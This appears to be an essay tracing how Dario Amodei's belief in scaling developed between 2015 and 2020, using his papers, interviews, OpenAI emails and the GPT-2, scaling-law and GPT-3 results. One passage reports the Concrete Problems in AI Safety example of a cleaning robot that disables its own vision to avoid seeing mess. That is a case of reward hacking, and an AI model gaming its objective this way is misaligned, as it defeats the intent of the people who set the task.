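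By "come out" he most likely meant the internal results he remembers seeing in 2017. In 2026 he described 2017 to Patel as "when Alec Radford was doing GPT-1", which sounds like work in progress. If so, he wrote the document in the second half of 2017, after the Transformer paper and about fifteen to twenty months before Sutton's essay.

Amodei may also be confusing GPT-1 with an earlier experiment. In April 2017 Radford and two colleagues released a recurrent network. They had trained it only to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, but it also learned to track whether a review was favourable. If Amodei is thinking of that result, the document could date from the spring of 2017. This would explain why he is unsure whether the Transformer paper came first, though he has said nothing that directly supports it.

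A date after June 2018 is the least likely. "The Bitter Lesson" would then have followed within nine months, and the Transformer paper would have been at least a year old, so he would have had little reason to be unsure about the order. However, a memo that he began in 2017 and shared again in 2018 would fit every clue.

OpenAI's emails from the summer of 2017 make it more believable that the memo was written that year. The company published some of them in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), a post about its dispute with Musk. OpenAI's work on the video game Dota had shown that it would need far more compute than it had imagined. On 12 July Sutskever wrote that spending on hardware would have to rise exponentially each year, but that there was reason to believe artificial general intelligence could be built "with less than $10B in hardware". The largest training runs were growing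 about tenfold a year at the time, according to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. So a memo on the importance of compute would have been timely, and the colleagues who read it would already have accepted a good part of it.

A dated copy would establish when the document was written, as would a message from someone who received it at the time. The text alone might be enough, because a mention of the Transformer or of GPT-1's published scores would rule out the earlier dates. But even the latest plausible date, the second half of 2018, is before GPT-2, the scaling laws and Sutton's essay.

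### Comparison with "The Bitter Lesson"

Amodei told Patel that Sutton's hypothesis is "basically the same" as his. Sutton, a pioneer of RL, argues in "The Bitter Lesson" that seventy years of AI research show that general methods that can use more computation work best in the long run, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He says researchers prefer to build in what people know about a problem, which helps at first but later holds the system back.

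Sutton draws his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Many chess researchers had hoped to win by using human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when a program that searched through enormous numbers of moves beat the world champion in 1997. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton names search (working through many possibilities) and learning as two methods that keep improving with more computation.

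The two arguments share a core but are useful for different things. Sutton explains which research programmes win over decades, while Amodei's list is closer to a checklist for a single training run. Two of Amodei's seven factors concern data, which Sutton mentions only in passing. Sutton also doesn't discuss numerical stability or the need for an objective the model can keep improving on. "The Bitter Lesson" would tell a reader to use more compute, but would give little help if the model then stopped improving. Amodei's list, however, omits search. The two nearly agree on symmetries, because Sutton notes that modern vision systems keep convolution and a few similar regularities while dropping most other built-in knowledge.

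Neither text is about language models in particular. Amodei told Patel that when he wrote his, people were also working on robotics, on reasoning as a separate problem, and on game-playing systems such as AlphaGo. He meant it to cover all of these. This supports his statement that today's scaling of RL fits the hypothesis he held in 2017. He had already described the objective to Patel in 2023 as a choice between RL and next-word prediction, before developers had shown publicly that RL on language models scales in a similar way, so he did not add RL to the story afterwards. (Sutton, for his part, doubts that language models are the right thing to scale.)

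The general scope also limits what the document can show. Amodei has not reported that it named language as the best place to scale, or that it predicted how soon anything would happen. He told Patel that the blob idea gave him his main insight into intelligence, that it needs the right signal to learn from but no very specific conditions. That is close to the human-level claim, but he was describing what the idea taught him, not necessarily what he wrote down. He did not claim to have been first. He thought that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was perhaps "the first person who really knew it", and that Kurzweil had known it in a vaguer way.

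## What did Amodei say and publish about scale between 2015 and 2018?

The Big Blob of Compute document is not public, so the best check on Amodei's memory is what he published and said at the time. Between December 2015 and December 2018 he co-wrote two research papers that measured effects of scale, two blog posts on the same subject and a paper on AI safety, and gave several interviews. They show that he was studying scale from early on, and that by July 2017 he took seriously the idea that scaling might be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). In these papers, posts and transcripts he never calls that likely, and he never singles out language as the area in which to try it.

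### Speech recognition, 2015

*Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) described the speech recogniser that Amodei's team had built at Baidu. Its 34 authors appear in alphabetical order, so Amodei being listed first doesn't show how much of the work he did.

To measure the effect of more data, the team trained the same 68-million-parameter network on random samples of its 12,000 hours of English speech, then calculated the percentage of words the network got wrong.

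| Hours of training speech | Errors on ordinary recordings (%) | Errors on noisy recordings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2 | 51.0 |
| 1,200 | 13.8 | 23.0 |
| 2,400 | 11.7 | 20.4 |
| 6,000 | 9.5 | 15.9 |
| 12,000 | 8.5 | 13.6 |

The team called this a power law, which means that multiplying the data by a fixed factor cuts the error by the same proportion each time. They put the cut at about 40 per cent for each tenfold increase. The second tenfold increase in the table fits this, cutting the error by 39 per cent on ordinary recordings and 41 per cent on noisy ones. The first cut it by more than half, perhaps because a network of this size overfits 120 hours of speech. Five data points are too few to settle the exact shape of the curve, but the team concluded that a speech system would keep improving with more labelled data.

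In a second experiment, increasing the size of one type of recurrent network from 18 million to 100 million parameters lowered its error from 10.6 to 7.8 per cent, and the error was still falling at the largest size. Amodei later told Fridman that he didn't measure things precisely in those days. These measurements are cruder than the scaling laws of 2020 and are of error instead of loss, but they were published four years earlier and support a claim close to the one about loss.

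The paper also supports his account of what went into the 2017 Big Blob document, because it covers most of the factors he has since listed: compute, quantity of data, breadth of data, model size and normalisation. The team suspected that the variety of speakers, microphones and background noise mattered as much as the number of hours, but had no labels to test this. It also found that the benefit of normalisation depends on depth. Normalisation raised the error slightly in a network with one recurrent layer, from 13.6 to 14.4 per cent, but cut it from 10.8 to 9.5 per cent in a network with seven.

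Deep Speech 2 discussed human-level ability only in transcription. Amodei and his co-authors believed that their techniques would "continue to scale" and that a single speech system better than people in most situations was "imminently achievable". Their system already beat paid transcribers on three of four tests of people reading aloud, but in real background noise it got 21.8 per cent of words wrong, against 11.8 per cent for people. The paper briefly noted that large datasets and computational scale had also brought advances in vision and language, but it drew no conclusion about general intelligence.

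### A paper about accidents, 2016

By June 2016 Amodei was at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. His next major paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), describes five ways a learning system can cause accidents. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" expects accident problems to matter more "as AI capabilities advance", but it does not explain what would drive the advance. It names three trends that make accidents more pressing: the promise of RL, more complex agents and environments, and greater autonomy. It does not mention the growth of models, data or compute. It also avoids scenarios about superintelligent machines, on the grounds that they lead to imprecise speculation. At most, this supports a weak form of the abilities claim. The omission is only slight evidence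 about what Amodei believed, because a safety paper has little reason to explain where progress comes from.

That August, Amodei, who had just moved to OpenAI, discussed the paper with Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Ariel Conn introduced and published the conversation for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technology. Conn (2016) quotes Amodei in *Transcript* as saying that AI systems were "advancing very quickly" and that the stakes rise as they become more powerful.

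In 2016, while talking about safety, Amodei also drew a lesson from his work at Baidu that differs from the one he has drawn since ChatGPT. He said a speech recogniser trained on Americans without strong accents, speaking in quiet rooms, could be almost as good as a human and then do terribly on accented or noisy speech. In 2023 he told Patel that the same work had shown him how consistently scaling helps. The 2015 results support both lessons, since noise raises the error at every dataset size and more data lowers it at every level of noise.

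### What he said in July 2017

Amodei dates the Big Blob document to 2017. His fullest public statement from that year is a long interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. Wiblin published it on 21 July as *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), and Amodei seems to have recorded it early that month.

He said that AGI "definitely will eventually happen" but gave no date. Near the end he said he wanted to stay in research until AGI arrives, "whenever that is". When Wiblin asked whether it would be better for AI to come sooner, Amodei replied that the field was "relatively early in the game" and that he had no control over the pace.

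He was firmer about method, saying that statistical systems had beaten systems built from hand-written rules because what a machine sees and hears is too fuzzy for rules. He expected neural networks to be the foundation of a general intelligence, but perhaps not the whole of it. His example was theorem proving, in which a neural network chooses which known results to use next and a logical system checks that each step follows. He thought people do mathematics in much the same way, with "neural nets at the bottom" and symbolic reasoning on top. Under the strongest form of the scaling hypothesis, nobody has to engineer that upper layer, because a large enough network learns to reason by itself. Amodei left open whether a network would do this, which is somewhat at odds with his later statement that the Big Blob document was meant to cover reasoning as well.

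Amodei described OpenAI as focused on RL and on "learning across many environments", an agenda he considered very similar to DeepMind's. He said nothing else in the field came as close to the way people pursue distant goals such as a degree or a career. He did not mention training a model to predict text, but he had probably not yet seen any GPT-1 results.

Compute came up only in the last quarter of the interview, when Amodei was advising people on where to work. He said that industrial labs had more compute than universities, that this was one reason they were winning the competition for talent, and that most of the groundbreaking work of the past few years had come from them. He clearly thought compute mattered, but he did not argue that larger models would be more intelligent.

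The interview also covers Universe, a project Amodei had worked on. It connected a learning program to a web browser through the pixels on the screen, so the program could train on thousands of small games and other web tasks. The many copies of the program had to run out of sync with one another, which the learning methods of the time handled poorly. By July 2017 OpenAI was playing the project down. Amodei called it "a little bit ahead of its time" and said OpenAI was rebuilding the idea with environments that run in sync.

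Universe was an attempt to scale up the variety of a program's experience, one of the factors on Amodei's list, and it failed. Amodei blamed the tool and still believed in the idea, much as he later attributed other plateaus to numerical faults.

The most direct evidence from 2017 is a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, *Conversation with Dario Amodei*. Kaufman talked to Amodei in the first days of July and posted his summary on 4 July. According to his notes, AGI might take a long time if it needs far more computing power or many new breakthroughs in learning, but it might come soon if all it needs is "extensions of what we have today and a lot of scaling". The risk would be much higher in the second case, because researchers would have had less time to learn how to give AI systems complex goals.

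Kaufman's notes record Amodei presenting the human-level claim as one of two possibilities, without giving odds, in the same year to which he dates his document. Kaufman called the notes a rough summary, so the wording may not be Amodei's, but he wrote them within days and had no stake in making Amodei look far-sighted. They fit well with Amodei's recollection, in 2026, that he gave scaling an even chance in 2019, and less well with his statement to Fridman that he had become convinced by 2017.

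Two other appearances that year add little. TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017) is a podcast episode dated 29 November but recorded a few months earlier, so it probably reflects Amodei's views at about the time he spoke to Wiblin. The host's description lists robustness, alignment, Universe and the use of human feedback in RL, but does not mention scale. Amodei also gave *Invited talk 6* (2017) at a workshop on interpretable systems for safety-critical settings at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

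### What OpenAI's leaders were writing

While Amodei was giving these interviews, OpenAI's leaders were discussing compute much more bluntly. In its timeline of the dispute with Musk, OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars of compute to build AGI. That is a recollection written in 2024, but the emails OpenAI published with it are from the time.

The emails show that Sutskever changed his mind about the importance of scale. In February 2016 he told Musk that nobody could yet build AI because researchers lacked key ideas, and that massive clusters of chips help but "play a less important role". On 12 June 2017 he wrote that 95 per cent of progress comes from being able to run big experiments quickly. Between the two emails, researchers had learned to use hundreds of chips on a single experiment, so experiments could be a hundred times bigger without taking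 longer. Sutskever may well have told Amodei when they met in 2015 that the models just want to learn, as Amodei recounts, but a few months later he did not think scale was the main thing.

Much of his new confidence came from Dota 2, a video game that OpenAI's program learned by playing against itself. Sutskever reported that every experiment on the one-on-one version used more than a thousand processor cores, and that adding more improved performance. He expected the full five-on-five game to need experiments at least ten times larger. On 11 August 2017, the program beat the world's best players at the one-on-one version. This supports the claim about abilities, but only for one game.

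The evidence also came from reinforcement learning, not language. Sutskever listed self-play as "a key path to AGI", and in January 2018 Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, told Musk that self-play was the company's credible path. Neither proposed reaching AGI by predicting text. In December 2018, six months after GPT-1, Sam Altman reported "fast progress on language" to Musk.

Even Sutskever, an early believer in compute, did not think scale was enough. In his email of 12 July 2017, he put the cost of the hardware for AGI at under $10 billion but wrote that several key ideas were still missing, such as how to use an understanding of one thing to learn another. He thought researchers would find these ideas once they had enough hardware. He also predicted that within three years robotics would be "completely solved" and AI would consistently win programming contests, but neither had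 happened by July 2020.

The emails from 2016 to 2018 are mainly between Musk, Sutskever, Brockman, Altman and Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI. None of the visible text mentions Amodei, though OpenAI has blacked out some names. The 2026 trial was about OpenAI's structure and control, so the lawyers had little reason to look for a safety researcher's memos. The emails are good evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed in 2017, but they do not show that Amodei, who worked among those leaders, agreed.

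### Counting compute, 2018

In May 2018 Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez published *AI and compute*, an OpenAI post that estimates how much computation had gone into training well-known AI systems since 2012.

They counted only the compute used to train a single model, which they thought was the best guide to how powerful the best models are. They measured it in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations. Where a paper gave enough detail, they multiplied the number of operations the network needs for one example by the number of examples and passes through the data. Otherwise they multiplied the speed of the chips by the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their top speed. The two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days for AlexNet, and 0.30 and 0.25 for Deep Speech 2. The pair aimed to be right within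 a factor of two or three.

Compute in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, would have given a sevenfold increase.

Hernandez and Amodei wrote that in many fields "more compute seems to lead predictably to better performance". That is close to the loss claim and includes part of the abilities claim, but they gave no evidence for it. They measured how much compute developers used, not how well the resulting systems performed.

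They hedged this too. They said that massive compute sometimes only exposes the shortcomings of current algorithms, and they listed important results that had needed very little. One was the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, at 0.089 units. AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or about 1,700 units, some twenty times their estimate for Google's translation system. In 2018, the most striking examples of heavy compute came from games.

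They argued that the largest runs used hardware costing only a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware, so there was room for several more years of growth before cost became the limit. They thought it a mistake "to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". This is a very cautious claim about the timing of growth in compute. They also said that the world should prepare for systems "far outside today's capabilities", but did not say whether these would match human abilities.

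The trend soon slowed. At one doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run should have grown about 500-fold between AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, and GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 used about 3,500 units, only twice as many as AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero may have been unusually large for its time, so a longer period gives a fairer comparison. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for leading language models at five times a year, or one doubling every 5.2 months. That is about 3,000-fold over five years, compared with 100,000-fold at the tenfold yearly rate of 2018. Hernandez and Amodei were right that growth would continue, and it has lasted much longer than the short term they wrote about, but at a lower rate.

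### Can developers spend that much compute?

A developer gains little from ten times as many chips if they can't all work on the same model at once. OpenAI had said that this limited training between 2014 and 2016, when adding chips brought such poor returns that larger runs were hardly worth doing. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (December 2018), McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei worked out how far this limit could be raised. All three later co-founded Anthropic.

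At each step of training, the program uses a batch of examples to calculate the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters. A hundred chips can each process a hundredth of the batch, so bigger batches let more chips run in parallel. But the batch is only a sample of the data. When it is small, the gradient is mostly noise, and doubling the batch improves the step almost in proportion. Once the batch is so large that the gradient is nearly exact, doubling it wastes compute.

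The turning point is a quantity called the gradient noise scale. In its simple form it is

N = (variance of the gradient from one example to the next) ÷ (length of the true gradient)²

A step with a batch of B examples then makes this fraction of the greatest possible progress:

1 ÷ (1 + N/B)

A batch equal to the noise scale gets half the possible progress per step. A batch ten times smaller gets 9 per cent, and one ten times larger gets 91 per cent. Each tenfold increase in batch size takes ten times the compute per step, but the first makes each step more than five times as useful and the second less than doubles the progress.

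McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula on eight tasks, including recognising handwritten digits, predicting text and playing Dota. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within roughly a factor of ten. Image recognisers could use batches of up to tens of thousands of examples, while the Dota program could use more than a million. The noise scale also rose as a model improved during training.

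OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018), an accompanying post by the same three authors, argued that if better models and harder tasks can use larger batches, then training can use more chips as AI improves. It concluded that this removed one potential limit to the growth of AI systems, and that it highlighted "the possibility of rapid increases in AI capabilities over the next few years". (It gave the doubling time from the May post as 3.5 months, so OpenAI seems to have revised the figure slightly since.) Clark helped to edit the post and Olah commented on a draft, so five of Anthropic's future founders contributed to it.

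Of everything published under Amodei's name in these years, this comes closest to a claim about timing for AI in general, though it only describes a possibility. It supports the loss claim only indirectly, because the noise scale determines how quickly a developer can reach a given loss, not how low the loss can go.

### Why did he not say more?

The table sorts the record by the four claims. The emails contain the views of Sutskever and Brockman, and the TWIML row is based only on the episode's description.

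| Date | Source | Loss | Abilities | Human level | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | *Deep Speech 2* | Measured, as errors in speech | Speech only | Speech only | "Imminently", for speech |
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | No | Assumed | No | No |
| July 2017 | *Conversation with Dario Amodei* | No | No | Scaling as one possible route | Soon, if that route works |
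| July 2017 | Wiblin | No | No | AGI certain, route open | No date |
| 2016 to 2018 | Emails published by OpenAI | No | Yes, in Dota | Yes, with ideas still missing | Within years |
| November 2017 | TWIML AI | No | No | No | No |
| May 2018 | OpenAI, on compute | Asserted | Asserted | No | Growth in compute only |
| December 2018 | OpenAI, on batch size | Indirectly | No | No | Possible rapid gains in a few years |

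Amodei said little in public in 2017 about the view that a few simple factors decide AI progress, which is odd if he told his colleagues about it that year. He may have held the view with less confidence than he now remembers, which fits both the Wiblin interview and Kaufman's notes. If he did not yet hold it at all, he should have said nothing about it in private either, and he should have expected AGI to come by some other route. The interview fits that explanation fairly well, but the notes do not, because they record him naming scaling as a possible route in the same week or so.

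He may instead have believed firmly in scaling and kept quiet about it. If so, we would expect him to have been bolder in private than in public, and to have kept the subject out of his publications. He had a reason for restraint, since he told Wiblin that safety researchers shouldn't mention AGI with every other word. But he didn't act like someone guarding an insight. He talked about scaling to Kaufman, who was writing for a public blog, and ten months later he published on the growth of compute, where every competitor could read it.

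Perhaps Amodei did not discuss scale in these appearances because nobody asked him to. He led OpenAI's safety research, and Conn, the TWIML host and the workshop organisers all invited him to talk about that. But if this was the reason, he would have brought scale up when a question came close to it, as two of Wiblin's did. Wiblin asked whether there was any route to AI besides machine learning, which was an obvious opening for a believer in scale, and Amodei talked about rules, statistics and logical reasoning. Later Wiblin asked whether OpenAI might sell things to pay for more computing power, and Amodei said he was no expert and was not sure that a non-profit could. Within days Sutskever was asking Musk to help pay for 5,000 chips in place of OpenAI's 600, and Brockman and Musk were discussing whether OpenAI should stay a non-profit. Either Amodei was not part of those discussions or he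 was being discreet.

A mixture of the first and third explanations fits best. In mid-2017 Amodei thought scaling might be enough and said so when discussing how long AGI would take, but he did not yet treat it as the main thing to tell people about AI. By May 2018 he thought the growth of compute was worth its own post. OpenAI had succeeded at Dota by then and, if his memory is right, he had seen the first results from GPT-1.

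## How did the belief become a measured law in 2019 and 2020?

In May 2018 Amodei and Hernandez could show how fast developers were increasing the compute they used for training, but not what effect the extra compute had. Amodei and his colleagues at OpenAI worked that out over the next two years. They started with a language model that could do a few things it hadn't been trained to do. By May 2020 they had a formula for how loss falls with scale and had tested it on a model more than a hundred times larger than the first.

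### GPT-2's bad French

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The team had trained it in four sizes, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, solely to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested it on other tasks without further training. To test translation, they showed the model some English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and the French version, then gave it a new English sentence and let it continue.

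GPT-2 translated badly. It scored 5 when translating into French on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a machine's translation matches a human one. That is slightly worse than swapping each word for its dictionary equivalent. It scored 11.5 when translating into English, while the best system trained without translated examples scored 33.5. Yet Radford and colleagues called the result "surprising to us", because they had deliberately removed pages that weren't in English from the training data. When they checked, they found about 10 megabytes of French, roughly one part in 4,000. Some of it came from English articles that quoted a French phrase and explained it.

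The score showed that GPT-2 was useless to anyone who wanted a translator, and the team itself wrote that the model's performance without task-specific training was "far from use-able". But people interested in where the skill came from could also see a model that had picked up some French from scraps, because knowing it helped a little with predicting the next word. To them, the score mattered less than whether it would rise with the model's size.

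The GPT-2 results gave evidence that larger models would perform better. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the four models got 46, 55, 60 and 63 per cent right, from smallest to largest. The largest correctly answered 4.1 per cent of a set of factual questions, while the smallest did no better than a program that always gives the most common answer. But sceptics could point out that GPT-2's summaries of news articles barely beat three sentences picked at random, and that it often answered a "who" question by finding a name in the text.

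People at OpenAI disagreed about GPT-2. OpenAI's 2019 announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, describes the model's translation and reading comprehension as "rudimentary" but also says the company is withholding the full version for fear of misuse. According to The Information's *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, some of Amodei's colleagues thought GPT-2 primitive and error-prone. Amodei said on a 2023 podcast that he had "freaked out" about what it was building toward, and added, "I didn't know if I was crazy or prescient." He was recalling his reaction years later, but the GPT-2 paper, which he co-wrote, does report that performance rose steadily with model size across tasks.

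### A fear about a model nobody had trained

A former OpenAI leader with knowledge of the talks told The Information that the safety team held up Microsoft's $1 billion investment for several months in 2019 because it worried that GPT-3, which OpenAI had not yet trained, could be AGI.

This would be valuable evidence, because it concerns something people did at the time and does not come from Amodei. But it is weak, because the source is anonymous, was speaking about seven years later and evidently resented the safety team, which "felt like a priesthood". A resentful colleague might well remember "we can't rule it out" as "they thought it was AGI". Amodei led the team, but the profile does not say that he raised the worry himself.

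Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025), describes a different obstacle to the deal. In Hao's account, Microsoft's chief executive and his colleagues were ready to invest, but Bill Gates held out because he was unimpressed by video games and robots and wanted a system that could digest books. In April 2019 a few OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2, and he softened enough for the deal to go ahead. Both accounts can be true, since a negotiation can stall on both sides, but Gates's doubts would explain a delay even if the safety team had no part in it.

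Hao also gives a milder account, in which Amodei came to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest path to AGI, though probably not all that it would take. This is consistent with Amodei's own recollection that the scaling hypothesis was an even bet in 2019. A serious fear that the next model might be AGI would imply a stronger belief than either account does. It would also have been a worse forecast, because GPT-3 could not spell a word backwards.

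### Measuring the curve

Kaplan and colleagues published the scaling laws in January 2020. They trained "a wide variety" of models, without giving a total, that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The training text was an enlarged version of GPT-2's, and they used between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of it. Most runs lasted 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, which amounts to nearly six passes through the full collection.

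Whichever quantity they varied, the loss followed a power law, which has the form

loss = (K ÷ X)^α

Here X is the number of parameters, tokens or units of compute, K is a constant and α, the exponent, sets how fast the loss falls. The constant depends on how the developer cuts text into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponents matter more:

| Quantity raised | Constant K | Exponent α | Loss after a tenfold rise | Rise needed to halve the loss |
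|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, with ample data | 8.8 × 10¹³ | 0.076 | 0.84 of what it was | About 9,000-fold |
| Tokens of data, with a large model | 5.4 × 10¹³ | 0.095 | 0.80 | About 1,500-fold |
| Compute in petaflop/s-days, spent in the best way | 3.1 × 10⁸ | 0.050 | 0.89 | About a million-fold |

If a model has a loss of 2.0, a larger model trained with ten times the compute would have a loss of about 1.78, because ten to the power of −0.05 is 0.89. The probability typically assigned to the correct next token rises from about 13.5 per cent to about 17 per cent. This gain is small for each token but compounds over a passage, so the larger model assigns a real paragraph of 100 tokens nearly three billion times the probability that the smaller one does.

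The compute exponent is the least direct of the three measurements. Measured directly from the training runs, it is 0.057. The team then corrected for compute wasted on batches of the wrong size, using the method McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei had published in 2018, and got 0.050. They also calculated it from separate fits to the way loss falls during training, which gave 0.054. The choice makes little difference, since a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.88 or 0.89 in every case.

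The shape of the network made little difference. One that was six layers deep and very wide came within 3 per cent of the loss of one shaped like GPT-2, which has 48 layers. The type of network mattered more. Recurrent networks, the kind Amodei had used at Baidu, matched Transformers on words near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones. The models had trained only on web pages, but their loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel with their loss on those pages, so they weren't just learning the quirks of one collection.

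Others had measured such curves before. Kaplan and colleagues name a 2017 paper, *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, as perhaps the closest to theirs. Greg Diamos, who had worked with Amodei at Baidu, co-wrote it. The OpenAI team added a much wider range and a set of equations a developer could use to plan a training run.

### How to spend ten times the compute

Developers could use the equations to decide how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training text. Doubling a model's size halves the amount of text it can be trained on within that budget.

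Kaplan and colleagues treated the loss as the sum of two parts. One comes from the model being too small and shrinks by about 5 per cent each time the model's size doubles. The other comes from stopping training too soon and shrinks by about 40 per cent each time the length of training doubles. Because longer training shrinks the second part so quickly, it soon becomes better to use the remaining compute on a larger model. On their figures, it is best to stop when unfinished training adds only about 10 per cent to the loss. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model more than five times larger and train it on less than twice as much text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data."

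This confuses readers because the table gives data the larger exponent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it an apparent contradiction. But the data exponent applies to a developer who has little text and trains on it repeatedly, while the advice is for one with plenty of text but limited compute.

The team noticed that this advice led to a contradiction. If data grows so slowly, there is eventually too little of it for the loss to keep falling at the rate the compute formula requires. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and called that point many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, announced four months later, used 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

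In their January 2020 paper, Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Amodei also suggested that the collision might mark the point at which Transformer language models "reach maximal performance", having extracted all the reliable information in text. This possible ceiling was only a few times beyond GPT-3's compute. They offered it as a conjecture and saw no sign of a bend in their own data. Still, they would have had little reason to raise it if they had been sure that text prediction would carry on to human-level ability.

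### What the formula leaves out

The scaling laws don't predict which abilities a model will have or when it will gain them. Kaplan and colleagues compared loss to economic output, which rises smoothly but can't be used to predict which technologies people will invent. They wrote that it would be important to find out whether lower loss leads to better results on actual tasks, which was still an open question for them.

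They also had no theory to explain the curves, and among their caveats they called the dependence on size and compute "especially mysterious". Without a theory, they wrote, it is hard to know when to trust the laws. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, still treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem, because the slope can differ from one range to another.

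A further omission is the floor. The formulas let the loss fall towards zero, although some words are unpredictable. *From Approximation to Emergence* writes the law as

loss = floor + A ÷ C^α

with C for compute, and A and α as measured constants. The floor changes how much a small improvement is worth. Suppose the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.8. If the floor is 1.0, the developer has removed a fifth of the avoidable loss, and if it is 1.5, two-fifths. A model near the floor may therefore be improving faster than its headline number suggests, a possibility the 2020 paper also raised.

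### The GPT-3 bet

The largest run in the scaling-law paper used about 14 petaflop/s-days of compute by the paper's own counting rule, and GPT-3 used about 270 times as much. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million in 2020, or several researchers' salaries for a year. According to Hao, Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer from Microsoft at once, but many colleagues doubted that it would work, and some argued for a more gradual approach. Brown and colleagues report that a bug left some test questions in GPT-3's training text and that retraining was not feasible because of the cost.

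The GPT-3 team followed the scaling laws and trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. They built eight, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and trained each on the same 300 billion tokens. The earlier formula predicts that 270 times the compute should cut the loss by about a quarter, from roughly 2.3 to 1.8. Those exact figures don't carry over, because GPT-3 was trained on a different mixture of text, so the test was whether loss plotted against compute, with both scales logarithmic, still followed a straight line. It did, with "only a slight (if any) departure" over two further orders of magnitude of compute.

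This was a real test of the loss claim, and the claim held. It is less clear how far the claim counts as a forecast, because the two papers came out only four months apart, and the authors may already have been training GPT-3, or seen its early losses, when they published the laws.

The formula could not have predicted how GPT-3 responded to examples. Brown and colleagues tested this by putting solved cases in front of a question, without changing any parameters. One task was to recover a word with stray symbols between its letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 got 8 per cent right with no examples, 45 per cent with one and 67 per cent with a hundred. Smaller models gained much less from the examples. In the paper's introduction, the team called it "plausible" that this skill would grow with scale, so they had at least considered the idea, though they wrote that sentence knowing the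 results.

GPT-3 also translated French much better than GPT-2 had. When given examples, it scored 39.2 from French into English, up from GPT-2's 11.5, and 32.6 from English into French, up from 5. Scale was not the only reason, because the team had stopped filtering out other languages, which made up 7 per cent of the words in the new training text. GPT-3 got 65 per cent of 374 analogy questions from the American college entrance exam right, while applicants had averaged 57 per cent. People shown short news articles could tell GPT-3's from real ones only 52 per cent of the time, close to guessing.

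GPT-3 did very badly on other tasks. It did no better than chance at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and it reversed the letters of a word correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. On a hard test of whether one sentence follows from another, every smaller model scored at chance and only the largest showed any sign of progress. Nobody could have predicted these successes and failures from the loss curve.

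### How few people expected it?

Branwen wrote that GPT-3 arrived "to remarkably little interest from researchers", without a blog post or a media campaign, and described the scaling hypothesis as an unpopular idea that was hard to prove in advance. Enthusiasts like Branwen tend to enjoy being in a minority, so Branwen may have overstated the lack of interest. But GPT-3 surprised Branwen too, which makes the essay more credible as evidence of the general mood.

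The GPT-3 paper corroborates this. Brown and colleagues quote other researchers who had noticed that doubling a model's size raised its score on the last-word test by only 1.5 points, and who concluded that making hardware and data larger by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". On the same test, GPT-3 beat the previous best by 8 points without examples and by 18 with them.

Two reports from early 2021 record surprise at GPT-3's abilities. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a workshop whose participants found it remarkable that these abilities came merely from scaling up the model and its data. Several of them expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) also describes "surprising behavior" that was mostly absent in GPT-2. Jack Clark co-wrote both reports, so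 neither is fully independent.

Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, however, other developers built language models of 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, so many people already thought that larger models would be better. The minority view was that a measured curve justified going straight to a model ten times the size of the largest of these, as OpenAI's team was willing to do.

A good part of that team later founded Anthropic:

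| Work | Date | Authors who later founded Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Dario Amodei |
| Scaling laws for language | January 2020 | Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown, Dario Amodei |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Brown, Mann, Kaplan, Clark, McCandlish, Dario Amodei |
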